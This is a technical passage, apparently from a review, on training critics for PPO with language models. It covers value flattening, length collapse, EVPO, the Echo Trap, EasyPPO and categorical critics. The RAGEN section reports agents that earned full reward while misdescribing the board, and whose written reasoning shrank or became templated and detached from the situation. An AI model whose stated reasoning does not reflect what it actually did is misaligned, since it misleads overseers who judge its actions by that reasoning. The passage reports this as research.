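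Even a perfect critic usually has an explained variance below 1, because outcomes also depend on randomness that the critic can't predict. If half the states in a batch have a true success probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the true values have a variance of 0.09 and the outcomes a variance of 0.25. The best possible score is then 0.36, so a critic that scores 0.3 can be excellent on one task and poor on another.

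A high explained variance can also be misleading, because a critic can achieve it without distinguishing between the messages in a conversation. Suppose the policy succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, in equal numbers. A critic that predicts 0.9 throughout every conversation with an easy prompt and 0.1 throughout every conversation with a hard one has an explained variance of 0.64, but it does no more than GRPO's group mean does.

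Explained variance also depends on the target it is measured against. A bootstrapped target contains the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic can match it easily. In one test with λ = 0.99, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that explained variance against such a target quickly approached 1 while training stayed unstable. Measuring against the reward actually received gave a more sensible value.

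Constant errors also don't affect EV. If each of the critic's four predictions in the first example were 0.2 higher, EV would still be 0.6. The offset would nevertheless add noise to the gradient unless the code later subtracts the average advantage. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean squared error instead of the variance of the errors, which would lower the score here to 0.44.

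### Checking predictions against fresh rollouts

To return to the middle of a written response, one only has to feed the partial text back to the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to test the critic of DeepSeekMath 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with PPO on competition mathematics, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. At each reasoning step they sampled 256 continuations and took the success rate as the true value, with a standard error of about 0.03 at most. (Over a conversation, the same test would also have to restore the user or the machine, which is possible in simulation but not with a real customer.)

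A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. Averages over a few fresh continuations, nine by default, were 70% to 90% accurate throughout. The critic's mistakes included rating nearly hopeless states as promising, and the reverse.

In another test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic ranked the best one highest. For most of training, its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing. Its error also grew towards the end of responses. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps vary too much.

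Yet explained variance, which they computed against the true values, was between 0.7 and 0.9, a range usually taken to indicate a well-trained critic. The critic captured much of the overall variation in values but could not rank the options available to the policy, which credit assignment requires.

The 65% figure should be interpreted with care because the 0.05 tolerance suits states whose outcome is nearly settled. For a state with a true value of 0.5, the closest averages that nine continuations can produce are 4/9 and 5/9, and both fall outside the tolerance. Nine-sample averages can score 70% to 90% only if most states are close to won or lost. That fits the paper's other finding that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success.

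Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with nine fresh continuations per step and kept PPO's other settings. The 7B model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time, although each update took 583 seconds instead of 312. A 1.1-billion-parameter model needed 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time. These results are much better evidence that the critic was limiting training than the accuracy figures are. The replacement also gave all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage, so more accurate values may not account for the whole gain.

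These critics date from 2024, and later designs differ. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* restricts predictions to the range of possible rewards, whereas an ordinary linear output can fall outside it. Wei and colleagues pretrain their mathematics critic. Both train the critic on final rewards and can show it the reference answer. But a more recent measurement shows that better targets and starting the critic's training early do not remove the problem by themselves.

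### Flat predictions

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, repeated the fresh-rollout test on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They trained the critic on final rewards with λ = 1, after 20 warm-up batches in which only the critic learned. For each of 64 responses, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations at every 5% of its length.

The true value often jumped from one stopping point to the next, for example when the policy found or lost the key idea, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions occurred within responses. This would explain how the critic in *VinePPO* could have high explained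 variance yet rank next steps almost at random.

They offer two causes. The first is in the loss. When every token of a response has the same target R, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average of (Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + average of (Vₜ − V̄)²

where V̄ is the critic's average prediction over the response. The last term is a penalty on any variation within the response. In the refund conversation above, the critic's average squared error of 0.34 consists of about 0.32 because its predictions were too low overall and 0.016 because they differed between turns.

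This penalty cannot be the full explanation. With unlimited data, the squared loss is smallest when the critic predicts the true value at every state, however sharply that value changes. Flattening must therefore come from limited data, limited training or the network itself. The second proposed cause is of this kind. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic processes nearly identical inputs and receives nearly identical gradients. Li and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it fell with the distance between tokens. Thousands of neighbouring tokens can therefore push the critic in the same direction, making their predictions move together. Noise also varies across prompts. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that prompts with more variable returns tend to produce larger critic gradients.

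FrozenLake is a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. Its true values are known, which allowed a cleaner comparison. As Li and colleagues enlarged the grid, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. However, they kept the training settings fixed, so the critic got less training per square on larger grids, and the result may partly reflect undertraining.

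Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus a fourth at 95% for long responses. Its errors about changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points, which are also the points the method trains on. The policy improved too:

| Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
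|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

Training the critic at 16 or 64 points brought the reward back towards that of ordinary PPO. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6% on the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points was not enough on its own. The spacing of the points or their coverage of the whole response must also matter. Adding the fourth point near the end cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.33 to 1.12 on the paper's measure, which supports the importance of coverage.

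### How a bad starting critic shortened answers

A critic's errors can also depend on position in the response. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one such failure in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. As soon as PPO training began, the responses got much shorter and accuracy on AIME competition problems fell. The automatic checker scored only the final answer and did not favor short responses, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages.

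A plot of the average advantage at each token position showed that earlier tokens received more positive advantages. The cause was the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses at their last token. It tends to give an unfinished response a low score because the text is incomplete, and the score rises as more text appears. A critic should instead predict how good the finished response will be. If its predictions rise merely because the text gets longer, GAE turns each rise into a positive advantage for the tokens just before it.

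If the critic's predictions rise by 0.001 per token for no good reason, then with λ = 0.95 a token far from the end receives a false advantage of 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02, and tokens near the end receive less. A steady rise would favour all but the last hundred or so tokens equally, because the effective horizon at this λ is only about 20 tokens. The slope Yuan and colleagues measured therefore suggests that the predictions rose fastest near the start. They argue that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote less, though they do not explain that last step in detail.

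Training could not easily repair the critic, because the critic's own target also used λ = 0.95 per token, so the final reward hardly reached the early tokens. If the critic did not generalize between distant positions, a correction at the end would move back roughly 20 tokens per round and take hundreds of rounds to cross an 8,000-token response. Real networks do generalize between positions, so this overstates the delay, but it shows why the critic needs a different λ.

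Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before reinforcement learning, they froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on the rewards those responses received. During reinforcement learning, they used λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
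| PPO with a pretrained critic only | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ | 41.9% |

At 16,000 tokens, the full method reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. After pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the plot of advantages, because pretraining acts directly on the suspected cause. The table doesn't include a run with separate λ but no pretraining, so it doesn't show how much separate λ would achieve alone.

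The policy still benefited from some bootstrapping. With the critic's λ held at 1, Yuan and colleagues got 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Pretraining the critic for longer helped only up to a point. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic pretrained for 150 steps overfitted.

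### Turning the critic off when it adds noise

If a critic is unreliable mainly at the start, the training code could ignore it until it improves. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide. Let S be the variance of the true values across states, E the variance of the critic's errors and N the variance due to luck after the prediction. At λ = 1, the advantage with a critic has variance E + N, and with a constant baseline it has variance S + N. Substituting these into the definition gives

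EV = (S − E) / (S + N)

Luck in the outcomes moves explained variance (EV) closer to zero but cannot change its sign. The critic removes noise if EV is positive and adds noise if it is negative. This assumes that the critic's errors are independent of the luck, which is false if the critic has already trained on the same outcomes.

In a PPO run on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets over several turns, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. During that time, gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. This alone shows only that the three occurred together, since a policy still learning the rules might produce all of them.

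Pan and colleagues therefore added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased, and collapsed completely with a standard deviation of 10, about twenty times the typical size of a prediction. This shows that a sufficiently bad critic can ruin a run, though real critics are rarely that bad. Interventions that reduce the effect of critic errors are closer to ordinary training. Using the batch mean in place of the critic for the first 50 steps on Sokoban, or the first 25 on FrozenLake, made learning faster and steadier, and so did training the critic alone for 200 steps first.

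Their method, EVPO, makes the choice at every training step. For each prompt, it computes explained variance over the trajectories that share the prompt, so a critic cannot pass merely by separating easy prompts from hard ones. If the result is positive, EVPO subtracts the critic's prediction, and otherwise it subtracts the group's mean reward. The best validation success rates were:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
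|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The models had 3 billion parameters for the three interactive tasks and 7 billion for mathematics. Each figure comes from 16 attempts at each of only 32 problems, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. On most tasks EVPO relied more on the critic as training went on, but on FrozenLake this trend reversed around step 80, when progress stalled.

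The proof covers the variance of the advantages when EV is known exactly. EVPO estimates EV from one batch, and lower advantage variance does not guarantee a better policy.

### The Echo Trap

Some failures appear in the policy's text before they appear in its reward. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small agents with PPO and GRPO on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop and Bandit, a one-turn betting game. Most runs used a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 trajectories for each of 8 prompts and at most five turns.

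In the betting game, the agent chooses between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, it made varied guesses about what the names implied. By step 150, it wrote almost the same sentence each time, saying it would choose Dragon without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. The policy repeats phrasing that once earned a reward, trains on those repetitions and explores less and less.

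They followed the average reward, the spread of rewards among trajectories from the same prompt, the entropy of the output (how unpredictable its tokens are) and the size of the gradient. In the PPO runs, the events came in this order:

| Task | Spread of rewards falls | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
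| Sokoban | Around step 10 | Collapses around step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps' warning of failure on two tasks but none on Sokoban. Gradient spikes came too late to be a useful warning, and runs rarely recovered after them. Entropy fell smoothly in healthy runs, while sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied failure.

The order of events can rule out some explanations. A gradient spike at step 90 cannot have caused the spread of rewards to fall at step 40. But an earlier change did not necessarily cause a later one, and a narrow spread may be harmless. On FrozenLake the spread narrowed while the policy was close to its best performance, and a policy that solved every problem would have no spread in its rewards.

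Wang and colleagues tested the link by training only on the prompts with the widest spread. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it throughout the run. So training on low-spread prompts contributed to the collapse. It is less clear that the repetitive phrasing also contributed, because the filter changed the training data and not the phrasing directly.

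On Sokoban and the betting game, PPO lasted longer than GRPO before failing and scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smoother reward estimates from the critic. On FrozenLake, PPO was less stable than GRPO. The researchers suggest that slippery ice makes similar positions lead to very different outcomes, so the critic has trouble learning their values. On WebShop, where the model started with a higher reward, both methods succeeded.

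The FrozenLake explanation is plausible, but the result did not carry over to Pan and colleagues' experiments, where PPO beat GRPO on FrozenLake by 61.1% to 23.4%. Their model was six times larger and they tuned the settings for each task, and either difference could be responsible. The *RAGEN* agents were also weak in absolute terms. Even with filtering and other stabilizing changes, reinforcement learning reached 20.3% on Sokoban, while supervised training on solutions from a search program reached 74.6%. Collapse in such small models may differ from collapse in large ones.

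An agent can also earn a high reward despite poor reasoning. In one Sokoban game, the agent misdescribed the board on several turns but still pushed the box onto the target and earned full reward. Over 200 steps of training on this task, the average length of the agent's written reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90. This matters for alignment because people may rely on written reasoning to judge why an agent acted as it did.

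Entropy turns out to be a poor guide to this problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the situation, a failure they call template collapse. Write X for the situation and Z for the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning then splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The usual entropy measurements track H(Z | X), the variety of reasoning within one situation. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information the reasoning carries about the situation that prompted it. H(Z | X) can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero.

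The second part is estimated by computing how probable the model finds a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored the prompt would be matched to the correct one by chance only 1.6% of the time. One version of this measure had a modest rank correlation with final performance in the expected direction (+0.39), while entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

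*RAGEN-2* also suggests why filtering by reward spread helps. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from the task separately from the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the other was about the same in every group. When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, most of the update therefore comes from terms that don't depend on how well the agent did the task.

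## Ablation experiments on implementation details

The formulas for PPO don't specify every implementation detail, such as whether to rescale rewards or how to handle a reply that reaches the length limit. In an ablation experiment, researchers change one of these details, hold the rest fixed and train again.

### Early studies of PPO code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, counted nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. One divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. Another, value clipping, limits how far the critic's prediction can usefully move in one round of updates. The team ran PPO on simulated walking robots with and without such additions, and did the same with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, which limits each update with an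 explicit KL divergence constraint. Each figure below is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, adding PPO's implementation details raised reward by up to 557 points, while the choice between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. On Humanoid, TRPO with those details outperformed PPO.

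PPO without clipping, but with additions tuned to suit it, scored 2,867 on Walker, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. That is 13% worse than ordinary PPO on Walker and no worse on Humanoid. In the original PPO paper, removing clipping severely hurt performance. The results probably differ because Engstrom and colleagues searched for settings under which the unclipped version worked.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* tested every combination of four additions to PPO, with five random seeds for each. Reward scaling, learning rate annealing and orthogonal weight initialization all clearly affected performance. The paper did not list the fourth addition, value clipping, among those that mattered.

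These robots were controlled by tiny networks that started from random weights, so the same additions may not matter for a language model. Zheng and colleagues tested several of them on their 7-billion-parameter dialogue model. Reward scaling, which had mattered for the robots, made no visible difference. Normalizing the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range steadied training for a while, but the replies kept drifting as they had before earlier runs failed. Only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long, and they preferred the KL penalty.

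Initializing the critic from the reward model or from the supervised model gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues traced a collapse to a critic initialized from the reward model, but their responses were much longer, which made the critic's initial bias far harder to correct.

Zheng and colleagues combined the choices that worked into a recipe called PPO-max, which kept training stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's replies 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. This result supports the recipe as a whole, but the evidence for each choice is weaker because it comes from the training curves of short runs on part of the data.

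Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each and listed more than 20 details. Most of the list documents what a working program does, without switching each item off in turn, but several items have a clear mechanism:

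- Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise the same token gets a different probability on each pass, so the importance ratio is not 1 even before the first update.
- The marker that ends a text must differ from the one that pads short texts to equal length. If they are the same, supervised training masks both and the model never learns to stop.
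- A summary that does not end within its limit gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model has only learned to score finished text.

Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95 per token. This was tolerable because their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even in the longest ones, the final temporal-difference error still counted toward the first token's advantage with a weight of about 7%.

Some runs failed even with the implementation details right. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached a higher reward than the others, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to write long strings of words without spaces. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of such comparisons.

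### Dropping unfinished responses

The fixed score of −1 penalizes responses that reach the length limit. Many later implementations instead discard these unfinished responses because their rewards are thought to be mostly noise. This is common with GRPO. *EasyPPO* (Zhou et al.) shows that it can seriously harm PPO training if the responses are discarded from the critic's training as well as the policy's.

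The derivation is short. For one prompt, let C be the event that a response τ finishes, p the probability of C, and M = E[R | C] the average reward among finished responses. A critic that sees only finished responses learns to predict M. If the policy also trains only on finished responses, its average update is

E[ (R − M) · ∇ log π(τ) | C ]

To see what this update maximizes, write M as the sum of π(τ)R(τ) over finished responses, divided by p. The quotient rule gives

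∇M = E[ R · ∇ log π(τ) | C ] − M · ∇ log p

Since ∇ log p = E[ ∇ log π(τ) | C ], the right-hand side equals the update above. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward given that it finishes, and this objective does not penalize it for failing to finish.

Suppose a policy can choose between two plans. The careful plan always finishes and earns a reward of 0.5. The ambitious plan finishes 20% of the time and earns 0.9 when it does, but otherwise reaches the length limit and earns 0, so its average reward is 0.18. Among finished responses, though, its average is 0.9. Training only on those responses therefore pushes the policy towards always choosing the ambitious plan, which would leave 80% of responses unfinished.

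The proposed remedy is to keep unfinished responses in the critic's training and drop them only from the policy's. The critic then predicts V, the average reward over all responses, and the policy's average update becomes

∇M + (M − V) · ∇ log p

When finished responses earn more than average, the added term makes finishing more likely. It is a compromise because the policy still never trains on its failures to finish. In the example, the policy would end up choosing the ambitious plan about 31% of the time, with an average reward of 0.4. Training on all responses, finished or not, would lead it to choose the careful plan and earn 0.5. The derivation also treats a whole response as one action and assumes an accurate critic. With a separate prediction at each token, the identity may not hold exactly.

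Zhou and colleagues compared the options by training Qwen3.5-9B, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, on open-ended coding problems with graded scores. When they dropped unfinished responses from both the policy's and the critic's training, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. When they dropped none, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Dropping them only from the policy's training worked best, though the reward still fell sharply near step 160. On mathematics, dropping them from both again led to more unfinished responses and lower scores. The policy-only run initially performed about as well as the run that dropped none, but it also eventually collapsed.

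The same argument applies to an agent that reaches a limit on turns, since τ can be a whole trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between a natural ending and a time limit the most consequential implementation detail. If training only pauses an episode at a time limit, the critic should not assume that what follows has zero value. For a language model, the right treatment depends on whether the limit will also apply when the model is deployed. If it will, a reply that runs out of room has failed. If the limit exists only to save computation during training, a score of zero teaches the critic to undervalue long but promising work.

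### Weighting noisy prompts

Keeping unfinished responses makes the critic's training data noisier, and the amount of noise differs between prompts. Suppose the critic's last layer computes V = W · h, where h is the network's internal summary of the text. The gradient of half the squared error is (V − R)h, and its average squared length for a given state is

‖h‖² · [ (V − E[R])² + Var(R) ]

The first term in the brackets is the critic's real error and the second is noise in the outcome. Better predictions reduce only the first, so noise eventually makes up most of the total as the critic improves. For example, suppose one prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02 and another's have 0.3. When the critic is off by 0.1 on both, the noisier prompt's gradients are about 3 times as long. When the error has fallen to 0.02, they are over 10 times as long.

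Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, and set a minimum for this divisor so that prompts with identical rewards do not get unlimited weight. With unlimited data, the critic would still learn the same prediction at every state. Gradients from 512 coding responses at each of three checkpoints followed the pattern implied by the formula, and the weighting removed most of it. On mathematics the effect was less consistent, and some very large gradients remained.

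The weighting uses a standard deviation estimated from 16 or 32 responses to the same prompt, so it loses PPO's ability to learn from a single response per prompt.

The third change splits 512 responses into four mini-batches, each used for one update, to limit the effect of the remaining outliers. Training code usually shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and an outlier can cause it to shorten the gradient of its whole mini-batch. With four mini-batches, this affects only the 128 responses grouped with the outlier, but each mini-batch's gradient has four times the variance of a gradient computed from all 512.

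Without the noise weighting on the coding task, the critic's single-batch run dropped but recovered, while the run with four mini-batches collapsed and did not recover. With the weighting, both runs were stable. In a further test with 1 to 16 mini-batches, the critic's explained variance rose above zero sooner with more mini-batches, but 4 and 8 gave the best predictions later in training. The learning rate changed along with the number of mini-batches, so the test does not separate their effects.

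### How well EasyPPO held up

The full method combines the three changes. Zhou and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO, with VAPO, and with a categorical critic, which the team behind it calls HL-Gauss PPO and which is described below. The tasks were coding, competition mathematics and Search-R1, where a model can search for information over several turns before answering a question. The best validation scores, out of 100, were:

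| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Multi-turn search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses dropped from policy training only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with a categorical critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Best scores understate the difference because they come from before any collapse. On multi-turn search, the first, second and fourth methods in the table later fell to almost zero on all seven sets of questions, and the categorical critic lost much of its performance, while EasyPPO kept its gains. EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task.

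Each batch produced only one policy update, so drifting importance ratios and clipping did not cause these collapses. Ordinary PPO also used λ = 1, which rules out bias from bootstrapping. A poor critic could still add noise to the policy's updates, and on search the explained variance of the PPO and VAPO critics sometimes fell far below zero.

Explained variance was not a reliable warning sign. On coding, the categorical critic's explained variance approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed, perhaps because the collapsed policy was very easy to predict. On search, it stayed positive while performance declined.

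Most of these comparisons rest on one run per method. Zhou and colleagues repeated only two methods, and only on coding, with three different starting critics each. The baseline, which dropped unfinished responses only from policy training, collapsed in two of its three runs, and EasyPPO collapsed in none. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse, two collapses among six runs would both be in baseline runs one time in five, so this test is weak evidence by itself. The agreement across three tasks strengthens the case, but one run per task is too few to estimate how often EasyPPO would fail.

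In the main comparison, EasyPPO's critic also received four updates per batch and the other critics one, all at the same learning rate. Under the paper's own rule for scaling the learning rate, a critic with one update should have had twice that rate, so some of the baselines' critics may have been undertrained. More updates alone do not explain EasyPPO's results, however, because four updates without noise weighting led to collapse on the coding task.

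### Building a stable critic step by step

To expose faults in the training method, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 rounds on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so failure points to the optimization rather than the difficulty of the problems. The paper changed one component at a time and kept each change that helped.

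With λ = 1, the reward under ordinary PPO rose and then collapsed. Changing the clipping rule prevented the collapse. With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipping lets a token's probability rise from 0.001 only to 0.0012, but from 0.8 to 0.96. The replacement, DPPO, limits the absolute change in probability, so the same limit applies to rare and common tokens.

Lowering λ to 0.99 brought the instability back, and the paper used this setting as a stress test for the next two changes. Passing the critic's output through an arctangent, which limited its predictions to the range of possible rewards, made training stable enough for the reward to approach 1. Training the critic on the final reward instead of a bootstrapped target made learning even faster and steadier.

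The next change was to stop normalizing advantages. Most PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. If half of all attempts succeed and the critic always predicts 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. If 99% succeed and the critic always predicts 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and every advantage grows tenfold. Normalization therefore amplifies advantages more when the policy has little left to learn. In the small test, removing it left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition, which was not in the training data. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, the gain was modest.

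The paper then compared values of λ for the policy. With λ = 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy soon declined. With λ = 1, its accuracy did not show this decline, but it learned more slowly. Length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4 gave the best balance between learning speed and stable accuracy.

Giving the critic the reference answer also sped up training. In the small test, AIME accuracy peaked earlier and began to fall, a sign of overfitting. On the larger set, the answer helped without this drawback. When a judge scored open-ended replies against a list of criteria, showing those criteria to the critic raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

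Bounding the critic's predictions and leaving the advantages unnormalized also improved a strong critic-based baseline on two models with 30 billion parameters. On one of them, the baseline stopped improving on AIME after the first 100 steps. The paper presents these results as training curves without repeated seeds, and all of its tasks are single-turn. Bounding the predictions should transfer to any task with a known reward range. It is harder to guess whether α = 0.4 would suit a conversation in which most of the uncertainty comes from the user.

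Advantage normalization can matter in multi-turn training even without a critic. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that gives each trajectory a single advantage and then averages the loss over tokens. Suppose a success has an advantage of +0.5 and 100 tokens, and a failure has −0.5 and 300 tokens. The advantages average zero over the two trajectories but −0.25 over the 400 tokens, so the failure dominates the update. Normalizing over tokens removes this imbalance. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, this change raised the paper's measure of learning by 10.7 points over three matched seeds. The test used a model with 0.8 billion parameters and lasted only ten training steps.

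### Critics that classify

A critic can also learn by classification. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and trains the critic to assign a probability to each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, so neighbouring bins share some of the probability. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as V. The policy update stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

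A squared-error critic would converge to the same average with unlimited data, so any benefit has to come from easier or more accurate learning. Several variants help to locate the benefit. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics competitions for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% |
| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50% |
| 101 bins, all of the target in one bin | 14.86% |
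| 101 bins, target split between two neighbouring bins | 17.55% |
| 101 bins, bell curve | 18.74% |

The shape of the target improved average accuracy; classification and a larger output layer were not enough on their own. Widening the target's bell curve from 0.75 to 2 bin widths reduced the score to 16.48%, which removed most of the advantage over squared error.

In a fresh-rollout test with 256 continuations per point, *Start Classifying* found that the categorical critic's squared error was 19% lower than the ordinary critic's. The difference was largest at points where the policy would probably fail, which the ordinary critic overvalued.

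The paper also stresses that the new critic's advantages are more balanced. Late in training, the ordinary critic gave failures an average advantage of −0.60 and successes +0.23, while the categorical critic gave −0.47 and +0.46. The comparison with fresh continuations is better evidence for the new critic than this balance is, because with an accurate critic and λ = 1, advantages average zero, so the average sizes for failures and successes should match only if half of the attempts succeed.

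The gains extended to multi-turn tasks. On Search-R1, with up to six turns, average accuracy rose from 44.91% to 47.13%, with improvements on all seven question sets. On mathematics with a code tool and up to eight turns, it rose from 37.45% to 39.15%. The smoothing that mattered in the mathematics ablation was weaker on the search task, because the bins covered a wider range while the bell curve kept the same width. About three quarters of a target's probability fell into one bin, compared with half in mathematics. Smoothing may therefore not fully explain the gain on search.

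*EasyPPO* reports another team's test of the categorical critic. The critic beat ordinary PPO's best score on multi-turn search by 2.85 points but did worse on coding and mathematics. It also lost much of its search performance later in the run, so a higher peak score evidently does not guarantee protection against collapse.

### Which choices have evidence over several turns

Researchers have tested few of these choices separately on a multi-turn task, and the tasks they used are short compared with a long conversation. The table includes the critic-only warm-up that Pan and colleagues tested on small puzzle games.

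| Choice | Reported effect | Setting | Tested over several turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic learning rate | Zhou and colleagues varied it only together with mini-batch size, so its own effect is unknown | Coding, 9B model | No |
| Critic warm-up | Steadier training for Zheng and colleagues; no benefit in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*; faster and steadier learning for Pan and colleagues | Dialogue replies, 7B; 1,460 mathematics problems, 1.5B; puzzle games, 3B | Yes, in the puzzle games |
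| Critic mini-batch size | Four or eight per batch gave the best later predictions; four without noise weighting led to collapse | Coding, 9B | Only as part of EasyPPO |
| Value clipping | Not among the additions that clearly mattered to Engstrom and colleagues | Simulated robots | No |
| Advantage normalization | Removing it reduced overfitting in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*; normalizing over tokens instead of trajectories gained 10.7 points for Ruan and colleagues | Mathematics, 1.5B; ALFWorld, 0.8B | Yes, but only in a method without a critic |
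| λ for the policy | Length-adaptive λ gave the best balance in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*; λ = 1 worked best in *Start Classifying* | Mathematics, 1.5B and 7B | No |
| Unfinished responses | Dropping them from both networks made more responses run out of room; dropping them only from policy training gave mixed results | Coding, mathematics and search, 9B | Only the policy-only version, which raised the best search score but later collapsed |
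| Critic's output | Bounded predictions steadied training; a categorical critic gained 2.9 points on mathematics and 2.2 on search | Mathematics, 1.5B to 30B; search, 7B | Yes, for the categorical critic |

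## Experiments on assigning credit by token or by turn

When a model writes only one reply, the whole trajectory is a single turn. When there are several turns, whoever writes the training code has to decide where the critic makes its predictions, which stretch of text gets its own advantage, and which stretch gets its own importance ratio. Each can be set by token or by turn. Most papers on the subject change two or three of these choices at once, so their headline comparisons are harder to interpret than they first appear.

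Consider an agent that takes 20 turns of 400 tokens each. A token-level critic makes 8,000 predictions per trajectory, most of them in the middle of a sentence. A turn-level critic makes 20, each just after the user or tool has answered and before the policy starts to write. It never has to judge half a sentence, but it also gets far fewer training targets. (The loss is smaller than it looks, because with one final reward all 8,000 targets come from the same outcome.)

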